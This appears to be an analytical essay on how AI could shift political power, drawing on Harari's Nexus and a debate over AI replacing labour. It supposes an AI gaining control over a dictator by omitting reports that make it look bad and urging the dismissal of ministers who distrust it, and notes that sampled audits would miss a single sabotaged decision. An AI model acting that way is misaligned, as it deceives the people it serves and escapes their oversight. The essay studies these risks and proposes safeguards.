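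An AI system could gain control over a dictator without a robot rebellion. He might first let it summarise his reports because he has no time to read them all. If the summaries proved reliable, he might let it suggest whom to promote or investigate. It could then leave out reports that made it look bad and recommend dismissing ministers who distrusted it. Human advisers have done much the same. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control much of what reached him from Rome. According to SuperSummary's guide to Harari's *Nexus*, Harari says dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

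A ruler who understood this danger would keep some people to check the AI, but he might not need many. Suppose an automated government makes a million decisions a day and corrupts one in a thousand. If 100 auditors each check 100 decisions a day, they will find about ten corrupt ones, which should be enough to expose the problem. But if the AI sabotaged only one decision, such as whether to let a rival's troops through the palace gate, the auditors would have a 99% chance of missing it.

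Independent courts and newspapers could object to decisions that auditors had not sampled, but dictators usually suppress them because they can also object to the dictators' own decisions.

Harari gives a good reason why rulers *should* keep relying on people, but a weaker reason to expect that they will. The danger he describes comes from rulers who trust AI too much, and those rulers would be the most eager to replace their staff with it. They might then lose power to the AI, but other people would not necessarily gain any.

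More capable AI will not solve this problem unless it is also easier to verify. If a ruler could prove that his AI would always obey him, he would no longer need people to check it. But if AI became more capable without becoming more trustworthy, he would need people's judgment more, although their judgment might no longer be good enough.

A ruler would still depend on his people in some ways even if his AI were perfectly loyal. If he wanted them to prosper, he would have to learn from them what they wanted and what they knew about local conditions that nobody had written down. If he wanted them to accept his chosen heir, he would need their own agreement, because AI could not accept the heir on their behalf. A ruler who did not care whether his people prospered or accepted his heir would not need them for these purposes.

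### Bargaining while people are still needed

Automation will probably take years, and people will keep their votes, property and ability to revolt for much of that time. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* argues that people will use all three to protect themselves. It responds to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell argue that AI could replace labour completely. In their view, the owners of AI would then no longer need anyone else, and only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

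According to *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, this outcome could last only if it arrived overnight. Otherwise, people who saw their lives getting worse would revolt or vote for redistribution long before anyone had an army of robots. Populist parties already win elections by appealing to grievances, even though living standards are historically high.

This is a strong argument against the idea that people will passively accept poverty. But they may not all lose their jobs at once. If AI replaces translators this year, accountants next year and drivers five years later, each group may be too small to win on its own, and those who still have jobs may not want to pay higher taxes to help. The argument also allows for a coup by someone who promises to protect people from the owners of AI. That person would then control the machines, and might need the public as little as the owners did.

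Even if people won generous terms, a ruler might not keep to them. The vote helped make rulers' promises credible partly because people could cause trouble if a ruler took it away. Suppose people's refusal to cooperate would cost a ruler 50 units this year, but AI reduces that cost by 5 units every year. He promises them an income that costs him 20 units a year. If he compares only the costs in each year, he has a reason to keep his promise for the first six years. In the seventh, the two costs are equal, and after that breaking the promise would cost him less than keeping it.

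People who foresaw this would want something that a ruler could not easily take back. Shares in AI companies would give them an income without further promises from him, but they would need courts and police to protect those shares. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, finds it odd to imagine that AI with such fantastic abilities would still be subject to human control and the property laws of 2025. His doubt applies to ordinary shareholders as well as billionaires, because a ruler with obedient robots could confiscate the property of either.

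A share in the control of the machines might last longer than a promise of money. A country could require a court and a parliament to approve any order to use armed robots against the public, and build that requirement into the robots. This would help only if the court and parliament stayed independent and the ruler could not replace the software. People would have the best chance of winning this safeguard before the robots were in service, while a ruler still needed soldiers and technicians who could refuse to install robots that lacked it.
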